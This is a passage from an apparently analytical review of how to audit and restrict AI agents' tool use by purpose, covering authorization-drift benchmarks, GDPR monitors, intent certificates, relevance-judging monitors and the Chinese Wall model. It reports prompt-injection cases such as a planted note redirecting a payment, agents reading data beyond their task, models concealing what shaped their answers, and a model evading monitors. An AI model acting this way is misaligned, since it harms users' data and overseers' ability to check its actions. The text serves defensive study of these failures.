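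Their harder case is a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington that will pay for his travel. He would normally drive to either city, but he doesn't have time to drive to both, so he flies to both. The conference's auditor could object that he would have driven to Washington if it weren't for the meeting. His employer could object that a flight to Washington doesn't help him reach New York.

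One way to find an action's purposes is to remove each purpose in turn and see whether the traveler would still have taken the action. Under this test, both flights are for both purposes, which suggests that the conference should also pay for the flight to New York. The researchers' intuition, which their model cannot express, is that he flew to Washington for the lecture, under the constraint that he also had to attend the meeting.

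The same difficulty would arise at the accounting firm if Ana asked for Miller's tax return and a pension offer in one request. The assistant would then read the payroll file once for both tasks. An audit for tax work would accept that reading, because an assistant working only on taxes would also have needed the file, but it would reject the email with the offer.

### AI agents are poor planners

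Tschantz and colleagues list four possible explanations when an audit flags a log: the actor had another purpose, used forbidden information, understood the environment differently, or planned badly. AI agents plan badly so often that a flag is only weak evidence of the other three. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two fairly small models on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. In 82.8% of the runs, the agent made at least one tool call that it could have left out or merged with a neighbouring call. The agent could have skipped 68% of all its calls and still had the evidence for its answer.

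Bad planning causes false alarms under an only-for rule, but under a not-for rule it can hide violations, which is worse. This happens because AUDIT clears any log that no optimal plan for the forbidden purpose could have produced. If the assistant needlessly reads Miller's file three times before emailing the pension offer, its log fits no optimal marketing plan, so AUDIT clears it of marketing. The 2011 report anticipated this problem with human planners and suggested extra scrutiny when actions fit no permitted purpose and serve the forbidden one to some degree.

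Agents also spend much of their time exploring. *TraceLite* (2026) found that a coding agent running GPT-5.6-Luna used about 70% of its tool calls to locate code and 2.5% to edit it. An agent can't know beforehand that a search will find nothing, even if the search looks redundant in hindsight. The 2013 model allows for this, because its planner may be unsure which state it is in and can benefit from looking.

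*LAMB* (2026) gives a definition that is easier to apply to agents. It calls an action redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and prepares no later step, judged only by what the agent knew before it acted. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) instead counts a "dead step" whenever a tool's output influences nothing later. That is a reasonable measure of efficiency but a poor test of purpose, because a sensible search of the right folder can turn out to be a dead step.

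Allowing exploration also creates a loophole, because almost any file might contain something new. While working on Miller's taxes, the assistant could open Northbank's forecasts to check whether they were relevant. The auditor has to ask whether the agent had any reason to expect them to be relevant. Unlike someone auditing a physician, the auditor can run the agent again. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a tool call as useful if it raises the expected correctness of the final answer. An auditor could estimate this effect by running the agent repeatedly with and without the call.

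*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) does without the ideal planner. It expresses purpose rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, so that software can enforce them while a process runs. But someone has to write down which sequences of events serve which purpose.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

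AI agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may state a purpose. Tschantz and colleagues considered an auditor who can compel people to explain their actions and then check the explanation against what they did. With an AI agent, the auditor also needs to know whether the written reasoning affected what the agent did.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that a model's reasoning can change its answer without the model later disclosing this. They inserted sentences into the reasoning of three open models, telling them to omit an obvious item from a list, such as Einstein from the century's greatest scientists. The models had included these items more than 99% of the time, but now did so only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason given. When asked why they had left the item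 out, the models disclosed the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases if it was hatred of humans, and in 14% to 71% if it sounded respectable. Otherwise they tended to make up an acceptable explanation. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the reasoning an agent wrote before a tool call than to its later explanation of the call.

Even the earlier reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models can justify an answer without mentioning the bias behind it, even when the question is ordinary and nobody is trying to mislead them. Models that think at length before answering were generally more faithful, but they also left out biases. Auditors may not have the full reasoning, since some companies release only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate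 Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may remove doubts and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

An agent's statements about what it will do are more reliable than its statements about why. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its announced move only 0.7% of the time, but the announced move didn't always follow from the model's reasons. In a third of the errors Wang could classify, the model gave plausible odds and the correct rule, then broke the rule, nearly always by playing too cautiously.

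A monitor must also be able to use the reasoning. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws, and gave the jury the code and the correct answer. The jury agreed with human graders in 42% of cases, while marking every analysis correct would have agreed with them in 53%. In a second experiment, a monitor correctly identified when a hint had changed a model's answer, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Anyone who proposes to judge purpose from an agent's reasoning should first show that this works better than using its tool calls alone.

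There is some evidence that models' explanations make their behaviour easier to predict. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. But newer models' written reasoning may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor could, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

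An incriminating statement is more useful to an auditor than an innocent one. If the assistant is working on the tax return and writes that Miller's salaries make the bakery a good pension prospect, the firm has good reason to investigate. If it writes only about tax, the firm still has to check whether each tool call could have contributed to the return.

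## Tying an agent's tool calls to a declared purpose

A monitor has to decide whether to allow each tool call before it runs, so unlike an auditor, it needs the purpose stated in advance. The operator can write a table that assigns each tool to a purpose, or the monitor can turn the user's request into a limited, temporary permission. Alternatively, a second model can judge whether each call is relevant to the request, or the agent can state the purpose itself.

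The choice matters most when an agent reads a prompt injection, because the attacker's text may influence anything a model then writes.

| Who sets the purpose | What an injected instruction can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, in a fixed table | Which permitted tool the agent calls, and with what arguments | The table, the list of purposes and the consent records |
| The user, through a certificate | Details that the certificate leaves open | The rights the agent already had |
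| A second model | The agent's call and, if the second model reads the same text, its judgement | Any fixed rules that turn judgements into decisions |
| The agent | Both the call and its stated purpose | Nothing that bears on purpose |

The last option gives almost no protection, because an agent that obeys an attacker can mislabel the call as well.

### How often agents stray without an attacker

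Agents also go beyond a task's purpose when nobody is attacking them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this authorization drift and presents a benchmark to measure it. In the paper's opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record needed to write it. One agent works from that record, while another first searches the private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

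Each of the benchmark's 648 tasks has a route that stays within the agent's authority and a tempting shortcut that exceeds it. Some tool results contain remarks that make the shortcut look useful without giving any instructions. The scoring software counts four types of drift: reading data the task doesn't need, using tools that aren't permitted, widening the task, and continuing after the task should have ended.

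Among the 13 models tested, those that completed at least 90% of tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 3% of runs but completed only 27% of its tasks. Most of the drift was avoidable, since at least one run finished without a violation in 86% of the tasks analysed. For the three models that drifted most, a task that caused drift once did so in about 83% to 86% of repeated runs.

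Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and they kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs drifted, so these rates don't estimate how often agents drift in ordinary use. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the two models they used for those trials, later had the highest drift rate. When a person checked 20 of the tasks, only 70% had a feasible way to finish within the limits. Some of the limits are also unwritten professional norms, so the benchmark partly measures whether an agent can guess them. Even so, the results are good evidence that being skilled at completing tasks doesn't make an agent stay within limits.

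Reading too much was the most common type of drift and usually happened in the first half of a run, while widening the task came later. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting how much context an agent may gather early in a run and later checking whether the task is already complete. Making agents plan before they act was a poor remedy. It cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among its compliant runs fell from 94% to 23%.

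### A fixed table of tools and purposes

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls and replies against four GDPR principles. The operator lists the permitted purposes, assigns each tool to one of them, and states which kinds of personal data each purpose needs. The paper's main example is an online shop's assistant.

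| Tools | Purpose | Data the purpose needs |
|---|---|---|
| Look up customer, refund item, notify customer | Support | Email address, order number |
| Order item | Sales | Email address, order number |
| Send marketing email | Marketing | Email address |

C-Trace records a session as a trace of events $e_1, \dots, e_n$, which are user messages, agent replies, tool calls, tool results, consents and requests for erasure. It labels each event $e$ with the categories of personal data it carries, $C(e)$, and the purposes it serves, $\Pi(e)$. The purposes come from the table, plus any others the request names.

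Let $D$ be the declared purposes and $N(\pi)$ the data that purpose $\pi$ needs. Let $L$ be the purposes for which the operator relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. The four rules, which Kahani and colleagues call predicates, are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_1 &: \; C(e_i) \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \pi \in \Pi(e_i) \setminus L \;\Rightarrow\; e_j = \mathrm{Consent}(\pi) \text{ for some } j < i \\
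P_2 &: \; \Pi(e_i) \subseteq D \\
P_3 &: \; e_i \text{ is a tool call} \;\Rightarrow\; C(e_i) \subseteq \bigcup_{\pi \in \Pi(e_i)} N(\pi) \\
P_4 &: \; e_i = \mathrm{Erasure}(s) \text{ and } j > i \;\Rightarrow\; e_j \text{ does not disclose } s
\end{aligned}
$$

$P_1$ requires consent before processing, and $P_2$ forbids any purpose the operator hasn't declared. $P_3$ limits a tool call to the data needed for its purposes. $P_4$ forbids disclosing a person's details after that person has asked to have them erased.

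Suppose a customer writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday and asks the assistant to sign them up. The assistant calls the marketing email tool. The table labels the call "marketing", and $P_1$ blocks it because the trace contains no consent to marketing. Only the shop's own consent mechanism, such as an opt-in box, can add a consent to the trace, so the customer's claim has no effect. The other rules would stop the assistant from exporting the customer's address to an undeclared analytics service, adding a date of birth to a customer lookup, or repeating an address after an erasure request. Instead of blocking a call that contains unnecessary data, C-Trace can also remove that data and check the call again.

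Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four GPT-4o-mini agents: the shop's assistant, an airline's customer service agent, a medical records assistant and a bank's assistant for checking new customers' identities. They configured the agents not to refuse requests, so that any protection would come from the monitor.

Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues, 100 aimed at each rule. In half, a program had reworded the requests to add false urgency, claims of authority or legal jargon. The other half opened with a prompt from a published collection of attacks and then named the tool to call. Each agent also received 100 harmless dialogues, half of which looked suspicious, for example because a customer volunteered an address.

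The researchers compared C-Trace with no monitor and with two filters that ignore the session's history. One blocks any call containing payment details, dates of birth, government identity numbers or health data. The other is Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal information. These are the attacks that succeeded against the shop's assistant, averaged over the two sources of attacks:

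| Attack | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing without consent | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Use for an undeclared purpose | 59% | 58% | 49% | 0% |
| Collecting unnecessary data | 90% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 50% | 47% | 50% | 0% |

The filters could detect sensitive data but not missing consent. The keyword filter also blocked 98% to 100% of harmless dialogues at the bank, where checking someone's identity requires the data it blocks. Another baseline, which blocked each call or reply with 50% probability, stopped 72% to 88% of harmless dialogues across the four agents. C-Trace let no attack succeed in the four case studies and blocked no harmless dialogues.

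Kahani and colleagues got that perfect score with exact labels. They say the monitor then catches every violation by construction, so the result confirms the logic of the rules but doesn't show how well they would work in a real company. To test imperfect labels, they randomly hid categories of data from the monitor. When each category had a 10% chance of being hidden, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule. When the chance was 50%, up to 60% got through. When they added false categories instead, the monitor blocked up to 16% of harmless dialogues at the 10% rate and up to 54% at the 50% rate.

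Attacks that reused data for an undeclared purpose still never succeeded, however much noise the researchers added. The noise affected only the data categories and left every purpose label correct, so this result isn't evidence of robustness. The experiment didn't test errors in assigning purpose, which is the harder task. For example, if the shop's assistant put an advertisement in a customer notification, the table would label the message "support" unless the request mentioned marketing.

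This problem may also appear in another check. The researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge violations by the unmonitored agents. The model agreed with the researchers' scoring in 88% of cases overall but only 71% for consent. They attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent.

Checking the rules added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, and 95% of checks took no more than 3.6 microseconds. A single model or tool call takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so rules of this kind wouldn't noticeably slow an agent. However, the tests used simple pattern matching to find personal data, and a more thorough detector would take longer.

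The attacks in these tests came through the user's side of the conversation, not through documents the agent read. An injected document couldn't change the table or forge a consent, but it could exploit what the table allows. The four rules check which kinds of data a call contains, but not who receives the data. If the notification tool accepted any address, an attacker could have the assistant send a customer's email address and order number to a stranger, and the call would be allowed under the support purpose.

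### A certificate made from the user's request

The operator's table is the same for every request, although most requests need only a few of the tools. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) narrows the permissions for each request. A gateway between the agent and its tools turns the user's message into an "intent certificate", a short-lived record of what that request justifies. The certificate lists the types of action it allows and forbids, such as reading, creating, deleting or exporting. It also specifies the records concerned, the largest permitted effect, the amount of human review and an expiry time.

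If $T_{\text{static}}$ is the set of tools that the agent's existing credentials allow, and $T_C$ the set that fits the certificate, the agent can use only

$$T_{\text{static}} \cap T_C.$$

A certificate can therefore remove a tool but never add one. If a user asks for a summary of this period's records, the gateway hides the export tool from the model. It then checks the arguments and likely effect of each call the model proposes. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, a call to create one for 2,350 fails. The gateway can also save a risky action as a draft for someone to approve.

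A certificate can be based only on the user's own message, not on attachments, web pages or tool results, so a document that says to export all records shouldn't add exporting to a certificate for a summary. According to Zhu and Wang, the agent can never exceed its existing rights, but it stays within the user's request only if the certificate is accurate and the gateway correctly predicts what each call will do. An attacker can still change details that the certificate leaves open.

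Accuracy was the weak point. Zhu and Wang had three open-weight models write the certificates and plan the tool calls in 306 trials. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system completed no unsafe action, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts. Of these, 24 went beyond the amount or the records the user had specified. In the other 16, a deceptive tool description led the model to a draft that the request didn't justify.

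The other 108 trials were ordinary requests, and the system completed none of them without human review. It produced a legitimate draft in 36, while 67 failed because the models wrote malformed calls or arguments. Those failures make it hard to tell how much useful work the certificates themselves would prevent.

The lack of unsafe actions is also weak evidence for certificates. Zhu and Wang didn't run the same models without certificates, and in an earlier scripted test, the gateway's existing controls had prevented every unsafe action on their own. But in that test, the existing controls also left unjustified high-risk tools visible or accepted unjustified drafts in all 74 attack or ambiguous cases. Accurate certificates reduced this to none, though the researchers had written those certificates themselves.

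When models wrote the drafts, they identified the type of action in 73% to 85% of requests but the right limits on records in only 18% to 58%. The researchers later applied stricter checks to the recorded trials, which would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 legitimate ones. The researchers designed these checks after studying the failures, so the checks may do worse on new tasks.

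Even a perfect certificate wouldn't have kept the accounting firm's assistant from marketing pensions to Miller's, because Ana herself asked which clients might buy one, and that request justifies reading client files. A certificate protects Ana from attackers and from the agent's mistakes. To also protect its clients from Ana, the firm has to set purposes that its staff can't change, through labels on the data or a table like C-Trace's.

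### A second model that judges relevance

A certificate has to cover in advance the actions a request will need. A second model can instead judge each call when the agent proposes it. In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), this model only chooses answers to five questions from a fixed list, and ordinary software then applies fixed rules to the answers.

| Question | Possible answers |
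|---|---|
| Does the user want an action or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a necessary preparation, as optional support, not at all |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

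The rules block a call if the user wanted only a conversation, if the goal is incomprehensible, or if the tool or its arguments don't fit the request. They also block a high-risk call if the goal is ambiguous or the call is only optional support. They allow all other low-risk calls, and high-risk calls that directly serve a clear goal or are necessary preparation for it. If the model gives an invalid answer, the software blocks the call.

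In the researchers' example, Alice asks her agent to return Bob's overpayment of $1,500. The list of transactions contains a note from an attacker, Eve, with an instruction to send the money to her. The transfer tool directly serves Alice's goal, so a rule about tools alone would allow the payment to Eve. But the call's arguments don't fit that goal, because Alice never mentioned Eve. The monitor refuses the call and returns the reason to the agent, which then pays Bob.

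Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit by running 7,545 attacks on each of two models, using the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo and its extension AgentDyn. MetaPermit reduced the share of successful attacks from 26.5% to zero with Qwen3-235B and from 2.9% to 0.08% with MiniMax-M2.7. In the six attacks that still counted as successful, the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, and no malicious call ran.

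During the attacks, Qwen3-235B completed 50% of users' tasks with MetaPermit and 62% without it. Completion fell most on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, for example from 61% to 15% on its everyday-life tasks. Third-party instructions in these tasks can be legitimate and useful, and MetaPermit probably blocks some of the steps they require. Completion of the everyday-life tasks was even lower with two competing defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard.

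The fixed rules improve on asking a model directly whether to allow a call. On a matched sample of attacks, Qwen3-235B completed 29% of users' tasks with MetaPermit, but 13% when the same model gave a direct verdict. The rules also made decisions somewhat more consistent. When the researchers submitted 50 requests 20 times each to MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit reached the same decision every time for 42% of the requests, compared with 32% for direct verdicts. On average, 90% of MetaPermit's decisions on a request matched the most common one. But more than half of the requests were sometimes allowed and sometimes denied, which would make a false denial difficult to investigate.

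Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved text can't influence the answers to the first two questions, because those answers depend only on the user's request. But in the system they tested, all five questions were in a single prompt that also contained tool results. They gave it 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed the rules and told the model which answers to choose. The first two answers changed from blocking to allowing in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Random variation could explain these changes, and asking the two questions separately, with only the user's request in the prompt, would show whether it does.

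The risk rating changed from high to low in 16.8% of cases. No malicious calls passed, because the model still recognised that the request didn't justify the arguments. This is encouraging evidence that MetaPermit can block known attacks, though the researchers acknowledge that fixed rules can't verify the model's answers. MetaPermit may also be less effective against agents that stray from their task unprompted. For example, searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email counts as optional support, which the rules allow if the model rates the search as low risk.

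### Purposes too broad to exclude anything

All these methods depend on a purpose narrow enough to exclude some tool calls or data. If the accounting firm declared a single purpose called "client services", assigned every tool to it and listed all client data as necessary, no tool call in its table could break $P_2$ or $P_3$. A milder case in the C-Trace tests is the bank's assistant, whose identity checks legitimately need an address, a date of birth, an email address and a government identity number. Attempts to make it collect too much produced a violation only 42% of the time, compared with 85% to 90% for the other agents, because fewer kinds of data counted as unnecessary.

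The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its report on agentic AI that one new risk is organisations choosing broad purposes because agents can do so many things. It also warns about systems that have no clear purposes or are connected to databases they don't need. A law firm's summary of the report, Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026), advises companies to set a specific purpose for each processing activity and not to use an agent's open-ended abilities to justify a broad one.

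Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Agentic artificial intelligence* that introducing an agent into an existing process can add new purposes to it, so the organisation has to review whether the process still complies with the law. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* notes that if an agent uses personal data for a new purpose, the organisation must inform the people concerned.

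Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think the ICO has misidentified the source of the problem. They argue that an agent's purpose can't be too wide independently of its programming, because its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and its tool permissions strictly limit it. If an agent reads more personal data than necessary, they blame the developer for failing to restrict its access.

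A purpose takes effect through permissions, since an agent that can't read payroll files can't misuse them. The ICO's concern is about purposes that organisations set, not ones that agents invent, and it also says that the choice of tools and data matters. A system prompt isn't a strict limit, because a model may fail to follow it. Permissions are firmer, but they can't separate two uses of the same data, such as the tax and marketing uses of Miller's payroll file.

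Osmond and Jego's criticism of the EU's AI Act is also hard to reconcile with their reply to the ICO. They object to the Act's reliance on a fixed "intended purpose" because a developer can't foresee the steps an agent will take. If that's right, the developer can't know in advance exactly which permissions each task will need.

A practical compromise is to choose an agent's permissions based on its purpose. Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* recommends deciding before deployment which data fields an agent needs, which outside services it may call and when a person must be involved. For instance, a purchasing agent may need only a supplier's risk score, not its complete lawsuit files. The accounting firm could replace its general file-reading tool with one that returns payroll data for tax returns and another that returns only contact details for marketing.

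### When purposes overlap or change

Some calls serve two purposes, such as a customer lookup for both support and analytics. C-Trace blocks such a call if either purpose is undeclared or lacks a required consent. It is less strict about data, allowing the call to carry anything that at least one of its purposes needs. Suppose the accounting firm's table assigned the email tool to both tax work and marketing, and Miller's had consented to both. A pension offer could then include employees' salaries, because tax work needs them. A request that names an additional purpose can widen the permitted data in the same way.

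The firm could instead provide one tool for sending tax documents and another for sending offers. This would make the table unambiguous, but the agent would then choose the purpose label whenever it chose a tool, so the monitor would still have to check that a message sent as a tax document isn't an advertisement.

The purpose can also change during a task. Zhu and Wang consider a user who asks an agent to find duplicate records, show them, and delete the one the user approves. A single certificate for the whole request would allow deletion while the agent was still searching. Their design first issues a certificate for searching and displaying records, then issues one for deletion only after the user approves a record. Certificates could expire after a set number of turns or once the permitted action is complete, although the prototype doesn't yet do this.

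Issuing certificates step by step works when the user is there to approve each change, but the AEPD describes an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar and arranges the travel without being asked. This agent has no request to base a certificate on, so the employer has to decide beforehand what it may do when it finds a trip.

Reuse of data after a lawful read is harder to control. Zhu and Wang say a certificate doesn't prove that every later use of the returned data fits the purpose. C-Trace can catch some reuse when it leads to another tool call. If the assistant sends its pension offer through a marketing tool and Miller's hasn't agreed to marketing, the monitor blocks the email. If Miller's has agreed, an offer that contains only an email address and no salaries will pass, because the monitor checks the data in the call, not the data the assistant used to decide whom to contact.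 Tschantz and colleagues' planning account covers that kind of use, but only by comparing the assistant's choices with those of an ideal planner.

Keeping the work separate is more dependable because nobody has to trace an influence through the model. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* describes the risk of purpose drift when one agent serves several processing activities, and gives logical or technical separation as the remedy. The accounting firm could answer Ana's pension question with a new assistant instance that has no access to the tax session or its stored memory. If the payroll file is also labelled for tax work only, the new instance never receives the salaries. Webber also proposes that session data expire automatically and that the agent's access end once the purpose is fulfilled.

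Separation has drawbacks too. Someone has to recognise that Ana's question starts a new purpose, even though she types it into the same conversation. She also loses the context that made the assistant convenient, including facts from the tax work that she may lawfully use for marketing, such as the bakery owner's name.

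## The Chinese Wall: past access that closes off competing clients

Separating an agent's work by purpose depends on someone noticing when the purpose changes. A Chinese Wall relies instead on a list of which clients compete and a record of whose files each requester has read. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) bases its model on the rules for market analysts at financial firms, who can't advise a company if they have inside knowledge of a competitor. The UK Stock Exchange's Chinese Wall requirements had the force of law, and correctly implementing them gave a firm a defence against some criminal charges.

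### The read rule

The model organises data at three levels. An object is a file about one company, a company dataset contains all the objects about that company, and a conflict-of-interest class contains the datasets of competing companies. Let $y(o)$ be the dataset of object $o$ and $x(o)$ its class. Two objects in the same dataset always have the same class.

The system also keeps a matrix, $N$, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Lampson's access matrix lists permissions, but this one records history. Every cell starts as false and becomes true when the subject first accesses the object. Subject $s$ may access object $o$ if every object $o'$ that $s$ has already accessed satisfies

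$$y(o') = y(o) \quad \text{or} \quad x(o') \neq x(o).$$

A new subject has accessed nothing, so the system grants its first request, whatever it is.

Brewer and Nash's example has a class for banks, which contains only Bank A, and a class for oil companies, which contains Oil Company A and Oil Company B. An analyst who reads Oil Company A's files first can still read Bank A's, because the two companies don't compete, but can no longer read Oil Company B's. If the analyst had read Oil Company B's files first, the system would refuse access to Oil Company A's instead.

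A subject can therefore read at most one dataset in each class. A firm needs at least $k$ subjects to cover a class of $k$ datasets, so its largest class sets the minimum for the whole firm. Brewer and Nash point out that this minimum may not be enough when people freely choose which datasets to read. If five analysts each cover a different one of five car makers, but all five also choose Oil Company A, none of them can then read Oil Company B's files.

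Sorting companies into classes is a simplification, because conflicts don't always divide them into separate groups. A bakery and a pharmacy might each compete with a supermarket but not with each other. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (Capozucca, Horne and colleagues, 2024) credits this objection to Lin, who made it the year the model appeared. It also cites a Unix version of the Chinese Wall that uses a table of conflicting pairs instead of classes.

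### The write rule

The read rule alone doesn't keep competitors' information apart. It allows one analyst to access Oil Company A and Bank A, and another to access Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's plans into one of Bank A's files, the second can read them and will then have information about both oil companies.

Brewer and Nash's write rule prevents this. It makes an exception for sanitized data, which disguises the company it came from so that analysts can compare a client with the rest of its sector. Sanitized data has its own dataset, $y_0$, in a class by itself, and everyone may read it. A subject may write to object $o$ only if the read rule allows access to $o$ and the subject has accessed no object $o'$ with

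$$y(o') \neq y(o) \quad \text{and} \quad y(o') \neq y_0.$$

The first analyst has read Oil Company A's files, so the system blocks the analyst from writing to Bank A's files. Brewer and Nash conclude that unsanitized information never leaves its own company's dataset.

Brewer and Nash assume that sanitizing is possible, but warn that it needs enough data to stop anyone from working out the source. The accounting firm wouldn't have enough, because only two of its clients are banks. If it published their average loan losses, Northbank could use its own figure to calculate Southbank's.

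The write rule also takes away permissions that a subject already had. An analyst who has read only Bank A's files can write to them, but after reading one of Oil Company A's files, the analyst can't write to either company's files. Capozucca and colleagues call this a surprising feature of the model, and programmers can easily get it wrong. A system that checks the full history before every write will correctly refuse, but one that grants write permission once and reuses it must withdraw that permission when the subject reads another company's file. When the researchers left this step out, their verification software showed that the system no longer satisfied the write rule. The same problem could arise if the firm gave an agent a reusable credential for Northbank's folder that still worked after the agent had read Miller's payroll.

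The original paper is also unclear about whether writing to a file counts as accessing it. If it doesn't, a subject that has read nothing confidential may write to every dataset. An assistant could then put a reminder of the tax deadline in both banks' folders before opening any client's files. Capozucca and colleagues found that both interpretations protect confidentiality.

*Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* reports a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's original proof. Capozucca and colleagues also think the proof about information flow does not justify its conclusion, because Brewer and Nash never properly define a flow. Capozucca's team defines it as a chain in which a subject reads one object and later writes to another, which the next subject reads, and so on. Using this definition and an explicit record of write permissions, they produced computer-checked proofs of the model's four theorems.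 This is strong evidence that the rules are sound, provided the system tracks every read and write.

### Users, subjects and a lattice of labels

Sandhu objects that the write rule makes the system almost useless. A subject that has read one company's files can write only to that company's dataset, and a subject that has read two companies' files can't write anything. A consultant with two clients could read their files but never save a report on either.

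Sandhu blames this on Brewer and Nash's use of "subject" for both a person and the programs that act for that person. The write rule guards against Trojan horses, so it needs to restrict programs, not the consultants a firm already trusts. A consultant should therefore be able to write to the files of two clients, as long as no single program can move information between them.

To achieve this, Sandhu gives every object a label with one position for each conflict-of-interest class. Each position names the company whose information the object contains, or has the symbol $\bot$ if there is none. With banks first and oil companies second, a Bank A file has the label $[\text{Bank A}, \bot]$, and public information has $[\bot, \bot]$. When someone combines information from two objects, the result has the combined label:

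$$
\begin{aligned}
[\text{Bank A}, \bot] \sqcup [\bot, \text{Oil A}] &= [\text{Bank A}, \text{Oil A}] \\
[\bot, \text{Oil A}] \sqcup [\bot, \text{Oil B}] &= \text{SYSHIGH}
\end{aligned}
$$

SYSHIGH marks a forbidden combination, and the system never gives that label to a subject. One label dominates another if it includes every company in the other, and SYSHIGH dominates everything. These labels form a lattice, meaning any two have a single lowest label that dominates both. A subject may read an object if the subject's label dominates the object's, and may write to an object if the object's label dominates the subject's.

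A person's label starts at $[\bot, \bot]$ and rises as that person reads about more companies. The system refuses any read that would raise it to SYSHIGH. For each session, the person logs in as a principal whose label is fixed and no higher than the person's own, and every program in that session runs with the principal's label. Once John has read about Bank A and Oil Company A, he can log in for Bank A to write its report, then log in for Oil Company A to write that company's report. He can also log in for both companies at once to compare them, but then his programs can write only to files labelled for both (or to SYSHIGH files, which nobody can read).

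Brewer and Nash rejected treating each combination of user and process as a separate subject, because a user could then read both oil companies' files through different processes. Sandhu's design separates people from programs but avoids this problem, because John's own label rises whichever program he uses. A system therefore needs two records, one of what each person has read and one of what each running program may contain.

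Brewer and Nash had also claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard model for military secrets, can't represent the Chinese Wall. They tried giving each analyst a fixed clearance in advance, which for three classes of three companies means choosing one of 27 combinations. The clearance doesn't show what an analyst has read, so when a colleague falls ill, a manager can't tell whether the analyst may safely take over a competing client. Sandhu shows that Bell-LaPadula's rules work once a person's label can rise. But that label records which company the person has read about in each class, so the policy still depends on past access.

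The number of possible labels can be a practical problem. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (2007) describes an implementation of Sandhu's scheme in which every login class must be defined in advance. With $N$ conflict classes of $C$ companies each, this requires $(C+1)^N$ login classes, or about 60 million for ten industries of five companies. Software that calculates each label only when needed avoids this problem.

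Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the write rule too strict, but changed the conflicts instead of the subjects. In his version, writing can create new conflicts. If an analyst who has read Bank A's files writes to an oil company's file, the oil company's data may now contain Bank A's secrets, so the system could put it in conflict with Bank B as well. Kessler proves that no subject can obtain sensitive information from two objects in conflict. Capozucca and colleagues warn that under a similar policy, one subject's write can remove another subject's existing read access, and the system as a whole becomes more restrictive.

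### What counts as having read

People can't unread a file, so Brewer and Nash's matrix keeps access records permanently. An agent can lose information when someone deletes its context, but it can also receive information without opening a file. A safe rule is to treat an agent as having read a client's data if that data could influence what the agent does next.

The context window, the text a language model receives at each step, clearly counts. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that changes the label on an agent's working memory as soon as the agent reads a protected record. This resembles Sandhu's rising label, except that information can still get out. A separate call to a language model compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. The system therefore blocks less of the agent's legitimate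 work than a strict write rule would, but its safety depends on the accuracy of that comparison.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without labels. A user asks an agent to read a document that partners may see, then a confidential quarterly report, and to send a summary of both to an outside partner. Each read looks safe, but nothing in either text reveals that the report must stay inside the company.

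Search results also count as access. If the accounting firm's assistant searches all client folders for "loan losses" and gets back one sentence from each bank, a single tool call has given it information from competing clients. The monitor has to check the label of each result before returning it, even if it has already approved the search.

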